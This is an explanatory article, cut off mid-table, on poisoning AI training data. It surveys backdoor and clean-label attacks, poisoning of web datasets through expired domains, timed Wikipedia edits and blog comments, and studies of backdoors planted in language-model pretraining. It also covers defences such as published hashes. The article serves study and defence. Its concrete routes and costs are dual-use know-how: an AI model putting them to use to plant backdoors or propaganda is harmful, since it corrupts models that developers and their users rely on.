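# Data poisoning: attacks on AI training data, the defences, and the national security case for protection

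## What data poisoning is and where it enters training

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples to change what a machine learning model learns. Machine learning models, whether they sort email or write essays, learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so a person who can change the examples can change the behaviour. A poisoned example, or poisoned document where the data are text, is one that the attacker planted or altered. Researchers state the amount of poison as either a poison rate (the share of training examples that are poisoned) or a poison count (the number of poisoned examples), and the two can give very different impressions of how hard an attack is.

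Data poisoning is older than today's language models. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues) showed that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless. A 2020 survey of industry practitioners, cited in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), found that organisations were significantly more afraid of poisoning than of other attacks on machine learning.

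### Who can touch the data

Training begins with collecting data. The developer of a language model gathers text, mostly by crawling the web, while a security company gathers samples of malware. Outsiders can influence the data at this stage without breaking into anything. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish passive manipulation, in which the attacker leaves corrupted data on the web for a crawler to find, from active manipulation, in which the attacker sends samples directly to a system that collects them, such as a chatbot or a spam filter. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) makes a similar point about malware. An attacker can seldom access an existing training database, but can supply samples to public repositories and honeypots (decoy machines that record the attacks they attract), which continually take in new ones.

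The next stage is data curation, which prepares raw web data for training. Software extracts the text of each page from its menus and advertising, filters out junk and removes duplicates. Some filters discard the pages with the highest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. At this stage, the developer's engineers and suppliers such as dataset vendors and labelling firms have direct access to the data. An outside attacker can still influence it indirectly, because poison that reads like ordinary prose passes the filters. An engineer who finds a suspicious document will want its provenance, a verifiable record of where the data came from and every change made to it. Without that record, the engineer cannot find what else came from the same source.

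Pretraining is the first and largest training stage of a language model, and uses mostly text collected from the web. In principle, nothing new enters the data at this stage, and only those running the training have access to it. But many organisations do not run the training themselves. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by how the victim's model is trained. Some victims train from scratch on data from untrusted sources, some download a pretrained model and adapt it, and others outsource all the training to a third party. In the last case, the trainer may be the attacker, and the customer never learns what data was used.

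Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent, using methods that include fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. The datasets are much smaller than a web crawl, and more people contribute to them by hand. Contractors write example answers, raters compare answers, and users give feedback that the developer keeps. Other models also supply some of the text. Because the datasets are small, a few dozen poisoned examples make up a much larger share of the data than they would in pretraining.

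*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out that attackers can also poison classifiers after deployment if operators retrain them on data collected in use. Microsoft designed its chatbot Tay to learn language from conversations with the public, but Tay learned offensive statements, which Cinà and colleagues count as a case of poisoning in practice. In federated learning, many users' devices train a shared model together. Each participant has complete control over the data and labels on one device, but these are only a small part of the whole.

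### What poisoning is not

An attacker can also mislead a finished model without interfering with its training. With images, this usually means altering an input, often too faintly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these adversarial attacks from poisoning by the access each requires. Adversarial attacks require control of the input at the moment of use but no access to training data, while poisoning requires a way into the training set. The two therefore suit different attackers. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer that wants a competitor's email to land in spam folders. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages, but it can send messages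 of its own to people whose mail trains the filter.

Prompt injection places instructions in text that a language model reads while in use, such as a web page it opens for a user. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, and its effect normally ends once the text has left the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes prompt injection from poisoning. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks for predictive systems, and adds supply chain attacks and direct and indirect prompt injection for generative ones. The same hostile web page might be used for both prompt injection, when an agent reads it, and poisoning, if a crawler later copies it into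 a training set.

Someone who holds the model can edit its weights directly instead of poisoning the data. Inspecting the training set doesn't protect against this, because the training set may be clean. The line between this and data poisoning is not always sharp, because an outside trainer can do both, as researchers did in a well-known experiment on traffic signs.

### Three aims and one formula

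The survey by Cinà and colleagues groups attacks into three kinds by the attacker's aim. An indiscriminate attack degrades the whole model until it is useless. A targeted attack changes the answer on chosen inputs, such as one person's face or one malicious file, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact. A backdoor attack teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, pattern or circumstance, called the trigger. The backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger, including inputs the attacker had not thought of during training. However, somebody or something has to put the trigger there, whereas a targeted attack needs no access to the input after training.

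Some of these aims cause much more visible damage than others. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and, separately, on 8,000 images of clothing, with poison rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. When they gave randomly chosen digits wrong labels at the 20% rate, the accuracy of a logistic regression classifier fell from about 90% to 83%, a loss that any routine test would reveal. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. For the backdoor, they stamped a small white square on some images and relabelled those images as a class of their choice. The attack success rate, which is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted, was between 96.7% and 100% in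 every condition, while accuracy on clean digits never changed by more than about 1.2 percentage points. The poison rates are high and the square is easy to see, so these figures are a poor guide to what a careful attacker would need, but they show that a good score on clean test data is almost no evidence against a backdoor.

One formula covers all of this. Let D be the clean training data and P the poisoned examples. Let θ stand for the model's weights, and L for the training loss, a number that is high when the model does badly on its training data. A is the attacker's own score for the finished model. The attacker's problem is then:

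> choose P to maximise A(θ(P)), where θ(P) is the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

The second half describes the victim, who unknowingly trains on clean and poisoned data together. The attacker controls only P, and only within limits, such as a cap on the number of examples or a requirement that a person wouldn't notice the changes. For an indiscriminate attack, A is the model's error on new, clean inputs. For a targeted attack, A is high when the model gives the attacker's intended wrong answer on the chosen inputs and stays accurate elsewhere. In a backdoor attack, the chosen inputs are those that contain the trigger.

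Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another. Solving it takes a lot of computation, because the attacker must train a model on each candidate for P to score it exactly. Goldblum and colleagues describe how researchers avoid this for neural networks by simulating a few steps of training and calculating how a change in the poison would alter the outcome. The attacker usually does not know D, so a common approach is to collect similar data, train a substitute model, craft the poison against it and rely on the poison also working on the real model. Many backdoor attacks, including the white square, use no optimisation.

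### A spam filter, worked through

In a constructed example, a naive Bayes spam filter is trained on 1,000 wanted messages and 1,000 spam messages, none of which contains a certain rare word. The filter records only whether each word is present in a message. For each word, it estimates the probability of the word appearing in a spam message and in a wanted one, then combines these estimates as though words occurred independently. To avoid giving a probability of zero to words missing from the training messages, it uses add-one smoothing, which takes the number of messages in a class that contain the word, adds one, and divides by the number of messages in the class plus two. For the rare word, this gives 1/1,002 in both classes, so the word has no effect on whether a message is classified as spam.

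An attacker now gets twenty messages containing the word into the training set, all labelled wanted. The estimate for wanted mail rises to 21/1,022 while the estimate for spam stays at 1/1,002, so the word now multiplies the odds that a message is wanted by about 20.6. Suppose the attacker then sends an advertisement whose other contents put the odds at 10 to 1 that it is spam. Adding the rare word changes the odds to roughly 2 to 1 that it is wanted, and the message passes the filter.

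More clean data does not help. With 10,000 clean messages of each kind and the same twenty poisoned ones, the poison rate drops from about 1% to about 0.1%, but the ratio is now 21/10,022 to 1/10,002, or about 21 to 1. In general, k poisoned messages among N clean ones of each kind give a ratio of (k + 1)(N + 2)/(N + k + 2), which approaches k + 1 as N grows. The number of poisoned messages decides the outcome because the word never appears in the clean data, which therefore cannot dilute them. If the word had appeared in 1% of the clean messages of both kinds, the same poison would have given a ratio of about 2.8 to 1 in the smaller dataset and 1.2 to 1 in the larger, and the filter would have stopped the advertisement both times. Whether something similar holds for language models has to be tested, and researchers later did so with 250 poisoned documents.

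The attacker can get the twenty messages labelled "wanted" by sending inoffensive messages that include the word, which the recipient correctly files as wanted. The SpamBayes attack worked in the opposite direction. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the attacker fills spam with words common in legitimate mail, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts sending legitimate mail to the spam folder. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, a shorter review by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes a commercial version in which a firm floods a customer with spam that mentions a rival's name, until the rival's own offers end up in the spam folder.

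### From one crafted point to poison with correct labels

Biggio and colleagues developed an early form of the optimisation approach in 2012. They attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin between them. The boundary shifts smoothly as a training point moves, so an attacker can calculate which way to move the point to do the most harm. The researchers copied a point from one class, gave it the label of the other, and moved it in small steps towards higher error, recalculating the boundary after each step. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, a single crafted point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they show. Flipping the label without moving the point raised it much less. They assumed the attacker knows the training data, which they call generally unrealistic but defend as a worst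 case. The results also varied considerably between runs because the training set was so small.

A model with 15% errors does not stay in service for long, but *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a poisoned model that would pass its owner's tests. In the paper's scenario, a customer hands the training to an outside firm and accepts the model if it is accurate on data the firm has not seen. The researchers took a set of 8,612 US traffic sign images and added copies of stop signs with a small sticker superimposed and the label "speed limit". They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower as stickers. The resulting networks classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on signs without stickers was 87% to 90%, against 90% for a network trained without the altered images. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their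 office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph rather than a road trial, but it shows that a physical sticker can also trigger the error.

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the network that became active only when the sticker was present. These neurons still responded to the sticker after the researchers retrained part of the network on clean Swedish signs, and accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs but 61.6% on stickered ones. The researchers then went beyond poisoning and manually multiplied the weights feeding those neurons. One choice of multiplier lowered accuracy to 45.1% on stickered signs and 68.3% on ordinary ones.

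The traffic sign attack has an obvious weakness. Anyone who leafs through the training data will find stop signs labelled as speed limits. Shafahi and colleagues showed in 2018 that poison can do without wrong labels. Most layers of an image classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws a boundary through the space that these numbers span. Two pictures that look nothing alike can lie close together in this feature space, because a well-chosen change to the pixels, too small to see, can move the features a long way. The attacker picks a target image t (a certain photograph of a fish, for instance) and a base image b from the class in which the target should end up (a dog), and looks for a picture x that minimises

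> ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term draws the picture towards the fish in feature space. The second keeps it looking like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. A human labeller sees a dog and correctly writes "dog". When the last layer learns from this example, the boundary swings round to bring the odd dog in with the other dogs, and the fish beside it comes along. The fish photograph itself is never altered and never appears in the training data.

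Shafahi and colleagues ran the attack 1,099 times on a dog-and-fish classifier, using a different target and a single poisoned image each time, and it always succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average. They attribute the perfect success rate to training only the last layer, which had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples and so could fit any of them. When they trained every layer, a single poisoned image did not work, because the early layers adjusted until they again grouped the image with its own class, away from the target. They then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, to reach success rates of up to 60%.

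Other attacks used correctly labelled images to plant backdoors. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) altered images so that they still looked plausible but were hard to classify by their contents, which left the trigger as the easiest thing for the model to learn from. The trigger is still visible in that training data. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) removed it. Its poisoned images look like the target class and carry that label, but in feature space they lie near pictures of another class with the trigger pasted on. After a model was fine-tuned on these images, its accuracy on unseen images fell from 98% to 40% when the trigger, a patch covering less than 2% of the picture, was present. The attack used a relatively large proportion of poisoned data, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class.

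These methods rely on knowledge of the feature extractor, and Goldblum and colleagues report that feature collisions are brittle when the attacker does not know the victim's architecture and training settings. *MetaPoison* (2020) reduced this reliance by returning to the bilevel problem and approximating it at the scale of real networks. The paper claims the first successful attack with correctly labelled poison on deep networks trained from random weights. Goldblum and colleagues add that the attack also worked against Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service, but that crafting the poison took many graphics processors.

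Pretraining a language model uses no separate labels. The model learns to predict the next piece of text from the preceding text, so each document supplies its own correct answers. Inspectors therefore can't look for mismatches between examples and labels, as they can with labelled pictures.

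## Getting poison into web data: expired domains, Wikipedia snapshots and public comments

Most poisoning experiments begin with the attacker's examples already in the training set. This is a sensible way to study what poison does to a model, but it leaves out how the examples get there, which matters to anyone who trains on web data. Attackers can publish anything on their own websites, but they don't know whether a developer's crawler will visit or whether the developer's filters will keep what it collects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways around this uncertainty. One uses web addresses that change hands, and the other uses the timetable of Wikipedia's backups.

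### Buying the address behind a picture

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, released in 2021, has about 408 million, each with a caption taken from the page where the picture appeared. Publishing only a list spares the makers the cost of storing the pictures and the legal risk of redistributing them. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset runs a program that visits each address and saves whatever it finds there.

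The content at a listed address may have changed by the time someone downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues use the name "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this, because the dataset's makers and its later users see different content at the same address. Their version relies on expired domain names. A website's owner in effect rents its domain name, and if the owner stops paying, anyone else can register the name and put new pictures at the old addresses. The attacker can't alter the captions or add addresses to the list, but doesn't need to guess when somebody will next download the dataset, because every download after the purchase will fetch the new pictures.

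The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Expired domains held between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images, depending on the dataset, and the oldest datasets generally had the highest shares. Only some of these domains were for sale. At July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. COYO-700M was vulnerable even on its release day, when $1,000 would have bought control of 0.1% of its images. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it, long enough for some of the first domains to lapse.

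Buying a domain in an old dataset harms only the people who download the dataset afterwards. To count these downloads, the researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the traffic for twelve months from August 2022. Their server received about 15 million requests a month. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's pictures on their domains, and if those pictures made up at least half of its requests. More than 800 downloads met both conditions. The true number was probably higher, because a user who spread the work over several machines would not have been counted. The server answered every image request with an error message, so nobody received a poisoned picture.

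### A thousand copies of one picture

How useful so few images are to an attacker depends on what a model learns from them. Carlini and colleagues tested this with a CLIP model, which turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and learns to give each picture numbers close to those of its caption. It classifies a new picture by finding the label with the closest numbers. The attacker can't write captions, but can choose domains by the captions that LAION-400M already attaches to their pictures.

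For each of ten labels, such as "apple", the researchers found 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and sat on domains for sale. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced each set of 1,000 with a single unrelated picture. After training on the whole dataset, the model gave six of the ten replacement pictures the label that the attacker wanted. In a second test, the researchers paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset's makers had flagged as unsafe, to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat the pictures as obscene. The filter did so for about nine of the ten.

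The poison for each picture was only 0.00025% of the data, or one image in 400,000. But a thousand copies of one picture is a large number, and the test used that same picture. A developer who removed duplicate images after downloading would probably have caught this version of the attack. To save money, the researchers ran all twenty attacks in one training run, so each success rate comes from ten pictures and a single model.

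They then looked for signs that somebody had already tried this. They treated a domain as suspicious if both its owner and its pictures had changed since the dataset's release. In Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset for which they had the original images, they compared pictures by visual similarity and found one such domain. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, nearly all of them presumably for ordinary reasons, so the researchers checked a sample of a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had attacked these two datasets on a large scale by 2022, but weaker evidence against a small, careful attack, because an attacker could have kept the new pictures similar enough to the old ones to escape the comparison.

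### An edit that outlives its correction

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site, so developers train on the snapshots that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at regular intervals. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but if the snapshot program copies the article first, the vandalism stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning poisoning because the attacker edits the article just before the program copies it.

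The attacker must predict roughly when a particular article will be copied. At the time of the study, snapshots of the English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs divided up the articles and copied them in numerical order, finishing in just under a day. They kept nearly the same pace each time, so an attacker could use one snapshot to estimate when the next would reach any given article. The researchers' predictions were usually right to within about 30 minutes, but they could reconstruct the true copying times only to within about 30 minutes too. They therefore assumed that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the copy. In 18 months of Wikipedia's editing records, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit.

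A malicious edit fails if it comes after the copy, or if it comes so early that an editor reverts it first. For an article i, let lᵢ equal 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 if it doesn't, and let rᵢ be the probability that an editor reverts it before the copy. The share of edits that end up in the snapshot is then

> the average, over all articles, of (1 − rᵢ)(1 − lᵢ)

Editing earlier reduces the risk of missing the copy but gives editors more time to revert the edit. With the best compromise, the result for the English Wikipedia was 6.5%. This is far below 32% because the researchers made pessimistic assumptions about both risks. They used the earliest possible copying time to decide whether an edit was late, and the latest possible time to calculate the risk of reversion.

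The 6.5% is closer to the chance that one edit to an arbitrary article ends up in the snapshot than to the share of Wikipedia that somebody could poison at once. The researchers acknowledge that anyone who edited millions of articles in a day would run into Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans. An attacker interested in only a few articles could try again after each reversion, which the estimate doesn't allow for. The researchers made no edits themselves, and the reversion times come from ordinary disputed edits. A false but plausible sentence might last much longer.

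Of 35 Wikipedias in other languages that the researchers analysed, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one. Estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a page will be copied. Developers of models for these languages also rely more on Wikipedia because they have less other text.

### Two remedies and their price

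Cryptographic hashes offer a simple remedy for split-view poisoning. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. If the makers of a dataset publish the hash of each image next to its address, the download program can compute the hash again and discard every image that doesn't match. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a different image with the same hash. But the method doesn't help if the attacker already controlled the page when the makers first collected the image, because the hash will then match the poisoned image.

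The main drawback of requiring an exact match is that websites often resize, crop or compress their pictures for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues downloaded Conceptual Captions 3M again in 2023. Of its 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. An exact-match check would have discarded 1.8 million usable pictures to stop an attack that nobody had yet observed. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that in some datasets about half the images no longer match after a year. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of the data, but an attacker can craft a picture to fool them.

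The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. They had contacted the makers of all ten datasets, and six now come with hashes: LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B, and Google's two Conceptual Captions datasets. LAION made the check optional because many users would rather keep the images it would reject. Three more datasets, including Falcon RefinedWeb, were released without hashes after the first version of the paper.

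The researchers also added an option to img2dataset, the most popular download program, to check images against published hashes. According to a 2024 copy of the documentation, the program computes a hash of every image by default, but users must turn on a separate setting to compare it with the published one. Users who keep the default settings therefore get a record of what they downloaded but no protection against a substituted picture.

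For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed making the copying time unpredictable or giving editors more time to react. If Wikimedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, a malicious edit would end up in the snapshot only about a tenth of the time. This assumes that the attacker doesn't restore the edit from another account. Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Going by past reversion times, editors would catch about 90% of vandalism within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. Both remedies depend on an editor noticing the malicious edit, so they do little for articles that few people read or for poison that looks like a legitimate edit.

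Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, and has since changed how it makes snapshots for other reasons. In January 2026, it decided to publish exports from a new system, end the mid-month snapshots and retire some of the older files (Wikimedia, 2026). Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* describes a system that builds the files from a table in a central data store, so the copying times measured in 2022 probably don't apply to it. The exports also come with SHA-256 hashes (Wikimedia, *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export*, 2025). Users can check these to confirm that a file arrived intact, but not to detect a malicious edit that was in the file from the start.

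Wikimedia described the new files as more stable but did not announce a random order or a review period. Its engineers also said they had no plans to stop using the old system to produce the main file of current articles, which is probably the most convenient file for training a language model. By August 2026, Wikimedia was offering snapshots once a month, so an attacker has fewer opportunities than in 2022, but still has some.

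### Comments on other people's pages

These defences do little to protect Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages from which developers take most of their pretraining text. Carlini and colleagues point out that it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors who review changes. It is also far larger than Wikipedia. In Dolma 3, the open dataset behind the Olmo 3 language models, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the available documents and Wikipedia 0.067%.

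Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach this larger body of text by posting comments on other people's websites. Spammers and propagandists have long used automated accounts to post such comments for people to read, but the attacker in the paper's scenario posts them for web crawlers to collect. The attacker has no access to the training pipeline and doesn't know which pages a developer will collect, so they post widely and hope that some of the comments end up in the training data.

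How many get through depends on curation, which earlier work on poisoning had mostly ignored. Graf and colleagues split the question into three probabilities and multiplied them:

> P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 edition of Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4%. They then replaced the comments with short poisoned ones, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through Dolma 3's text extraction software. The poisoned comments survived in 71.9% of cases. Finally, they applied Dolma 3's filters. Rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a test for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, which leaves about 5.5%.

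Out of 100,000 crawled pages, 3,400 have comments. The poison survives extraction on about 2,445 of them, and filtering leaves about 134. The paper's stated probabilities therefore give an inclusion probability of 0.13%, although its introduction gives 0.15%.

Whether a page survives filtering seems to depend much more on the rest of the page than on the comment. Pages with poisoned comments survived 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2%, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. Survival also didn't improve significantly when they had a language model rewrite the poisoned comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters. An attacker would probably gain more by choosing better pages, since many of the rejected ones were not in English.

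### How large is 0.13%?

Graf and colleagues compare their estimate of 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% of documents in Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. The comparison needs some care because their estimate is a share of the pages crawled, before filtering, while Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents in the finished dataset. Filtering also removes many ordinary pages, so the poisoned share of the finished dataset would be higher than 0.13%.

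The inclusion probability may instead be lower, because the 3.4% counts every page on which the researchers detected comments, and many of those pages don't let just anyone post. In their separate count of comment systems, 84,429 of 372,883 pages, about 23%, had a form that could accept a comment without an account. If these pages are otherwise typical, the inclusion probability for an attacker who never registers falls to about 0.03%, below Wikipedia's share. An attacker willing to create accounts could reach more pages with more work.

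A comment also makes up only part of its page. For example, a 37.5-word comment is 5% of a 750-word page, so poisoning 0.13% of such pages would change less than 0.007% of the words.

None of this helps a developer much if an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents. Graf and colleagues use 250 as their example because an earlier experiment found that many were enough to plant a simple backdoor. At a success rate of 0.13% per page, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages chosen at random. Most of those pages would have no comments section, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments.

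All of these are estimates from a simulation, because the researchers posted nothing on real websites for ethical reasons. On private copies of WordPress, which runs about 85% of the pages with comments, they confirmed that automated posting works under default settings and that a crawler then picks up the text. These tests left out the spam filters, moderators and login requirements of real sites, where a comment would also have to stay up until the next crawl. The researchers say they may have overestimated how many pages are open to attack. They also tested only one set of training-data filters, and the developers of commercial models don't publish theirs.

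### Why advertisements fail and rewritten claims survive

Advertising seems unlikely to get poisoned text into Common Crawl, even though anyone can buy space on thousands of websites through an automated exchange. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty. Advertisements load only when a browser runs the scripts on a page, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them.

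The researchers then visited 10,000 of the pages with a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the slots filled, but 76% of them held a separate frame from another site, which browsers isolate from the rest of the page, so its contents never became part of the page's text. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but this was suggested search topics from Google and stray bits of code, none of it from an advertiser. The study left out sponsored articles and other advertising that the website's owner approves, so these remain a possible, though slower, route.

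Some developers add a curation step in which a language model rewrites web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poison by planting four kinds in pages that had passed all the filters, then having GPT-4o mini paraphrase them. Strings of garbled characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and passages that repeated an instruction word for word survived in 1.0%. The third kind paired a trigger with a harmful answer. The trigger survived in only 6.7% of documents, but the harmful content survived in 70%. The fourth kind claimed that one company was better than another, and the claim survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore offers some protection against backdoors that depend on an odd string of characters, but much less against propaganda, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning.

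Developers could also remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the article above them. This would discard some useful text, since discussion threads often contain good explanations.

### What the comments did to models

To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues mixed known amounts of poison directly into pretraining text from Dolma 3 instead of planting it on the web. The poison consisted of questions and answers that favoured one company over a rival: Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters (weights), at three poison rates measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. They then tested each model on 20 pairs of new statements, identical except that the two company names were swapped. For each pair, they recorded whether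 the model gave the higher probability to the statement favouring the attacker's choice. A model with no preference would favour that company about 50% of the time.

They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of conversation and safe behaviour and tested them again. The table gives the rise in the score, in percentage points, over a model of the same size trained without poison.

| Model size | After pretraining, 0.001% poison | After pretraining, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison |
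|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

After pretraining at the highest poison rate, the largest model chose the attacker's favourite 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the clean model. The poison in these runs marked the user's question and the assistant's answer with labels that a filter could easily find. Plainer versions worked almost as well, including one with no labels, which raised the largest model's score by 18.2 points.

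Fine-tuning removed most of this effect. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the largest about 14%. With unlabelled poison, the most realistic kind for a comments section, the largest model ended up 0.3 points below the clean one. With only 20 test pairs for each rivalry, a shift of two or three points is hard to tell from chance. The test also measures which of two prepared statements a model assigns the higher probability, so it doesn't show how often the model would recommend Citroën. The largest model here is small by commercial standards. The trend in the table suggests that fine-tuning may work even better on larger models, but five small models aren't enough to establish that.

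At the lowest poison rate, the effect after pretraining grew with model size, from 3.0 to 11.2 points. Larger models may learn more from rare examples, or the effect may have grown because they trained on more poison. The researchers gave each model about 40 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest model trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest and, at the same poison rate, 20 times as much poison (roughly 520,000 tokens against 26,000). Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that holds the amount of poison fixed while the model and its training data grow.

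## Does a larger model need more poison? The 250-document experiment

Before 2025, researchers who studied poison in pretraining data usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1%. If attackers need a fixed percentage, larger models are safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker has to supply more poison. At 0.1%, an attacker would need a billion tokens of poison for every trillion tokens of training text.

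Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and tried four kinds of poison in separate runs. Three were backdoors, in which a trigger made the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and taught the model false facts or a preference for one product over another. When poison made up 0.1% of the training data, every kind except the harmful-request backdoor still had a measurable effect after the researchers turned the models into chatbots. They then reduced the poison for the gibberish backdoor tenfold at a time, and it clearly worked down to 0.001%, or one token in 100,000.

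They argued that poisoning 0.1% of the training data was practical, using Wikipedia as their example. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for the OLMo models they were imitating, so an attacker who could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia would poison about 0.27% of the whole dataset. But Wikipedia's editing limits would stop one attacker from changing that much at once, so 0.1% is probably harder to reach than this estimate suggests.

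The experiment couldn't show whether larger models need more poison. All five model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.001% always meant a million poisoned tokens, and the results couldn't separate the effect of the rate from the effect of the amount. Larger models leaked their prompts more readily, but the other attacks showed no clear pattern with size.

### Seventy-two models

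Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the two by fixing the number of poisoned documents while the models and their training data grew. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a computing budget. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

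The researchers also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to vary the data without changing the model. This made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each of the 24 resulting configurations with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

The experiment used the gibberish backdoor from the 2024 study. Each poisoned document contained the opening of an ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents randomly through the training data. They chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure in a model that has only been through pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests doesn't show at that stage, because the model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

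To test the attack, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages it had not seen in training, once with the trigger and once without. They counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded at that point. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

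A poisoned document averaged about 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to about 420,000 tokens. The table compares that fixed amount with what an attacker would need under the older assumption of 0.1%.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
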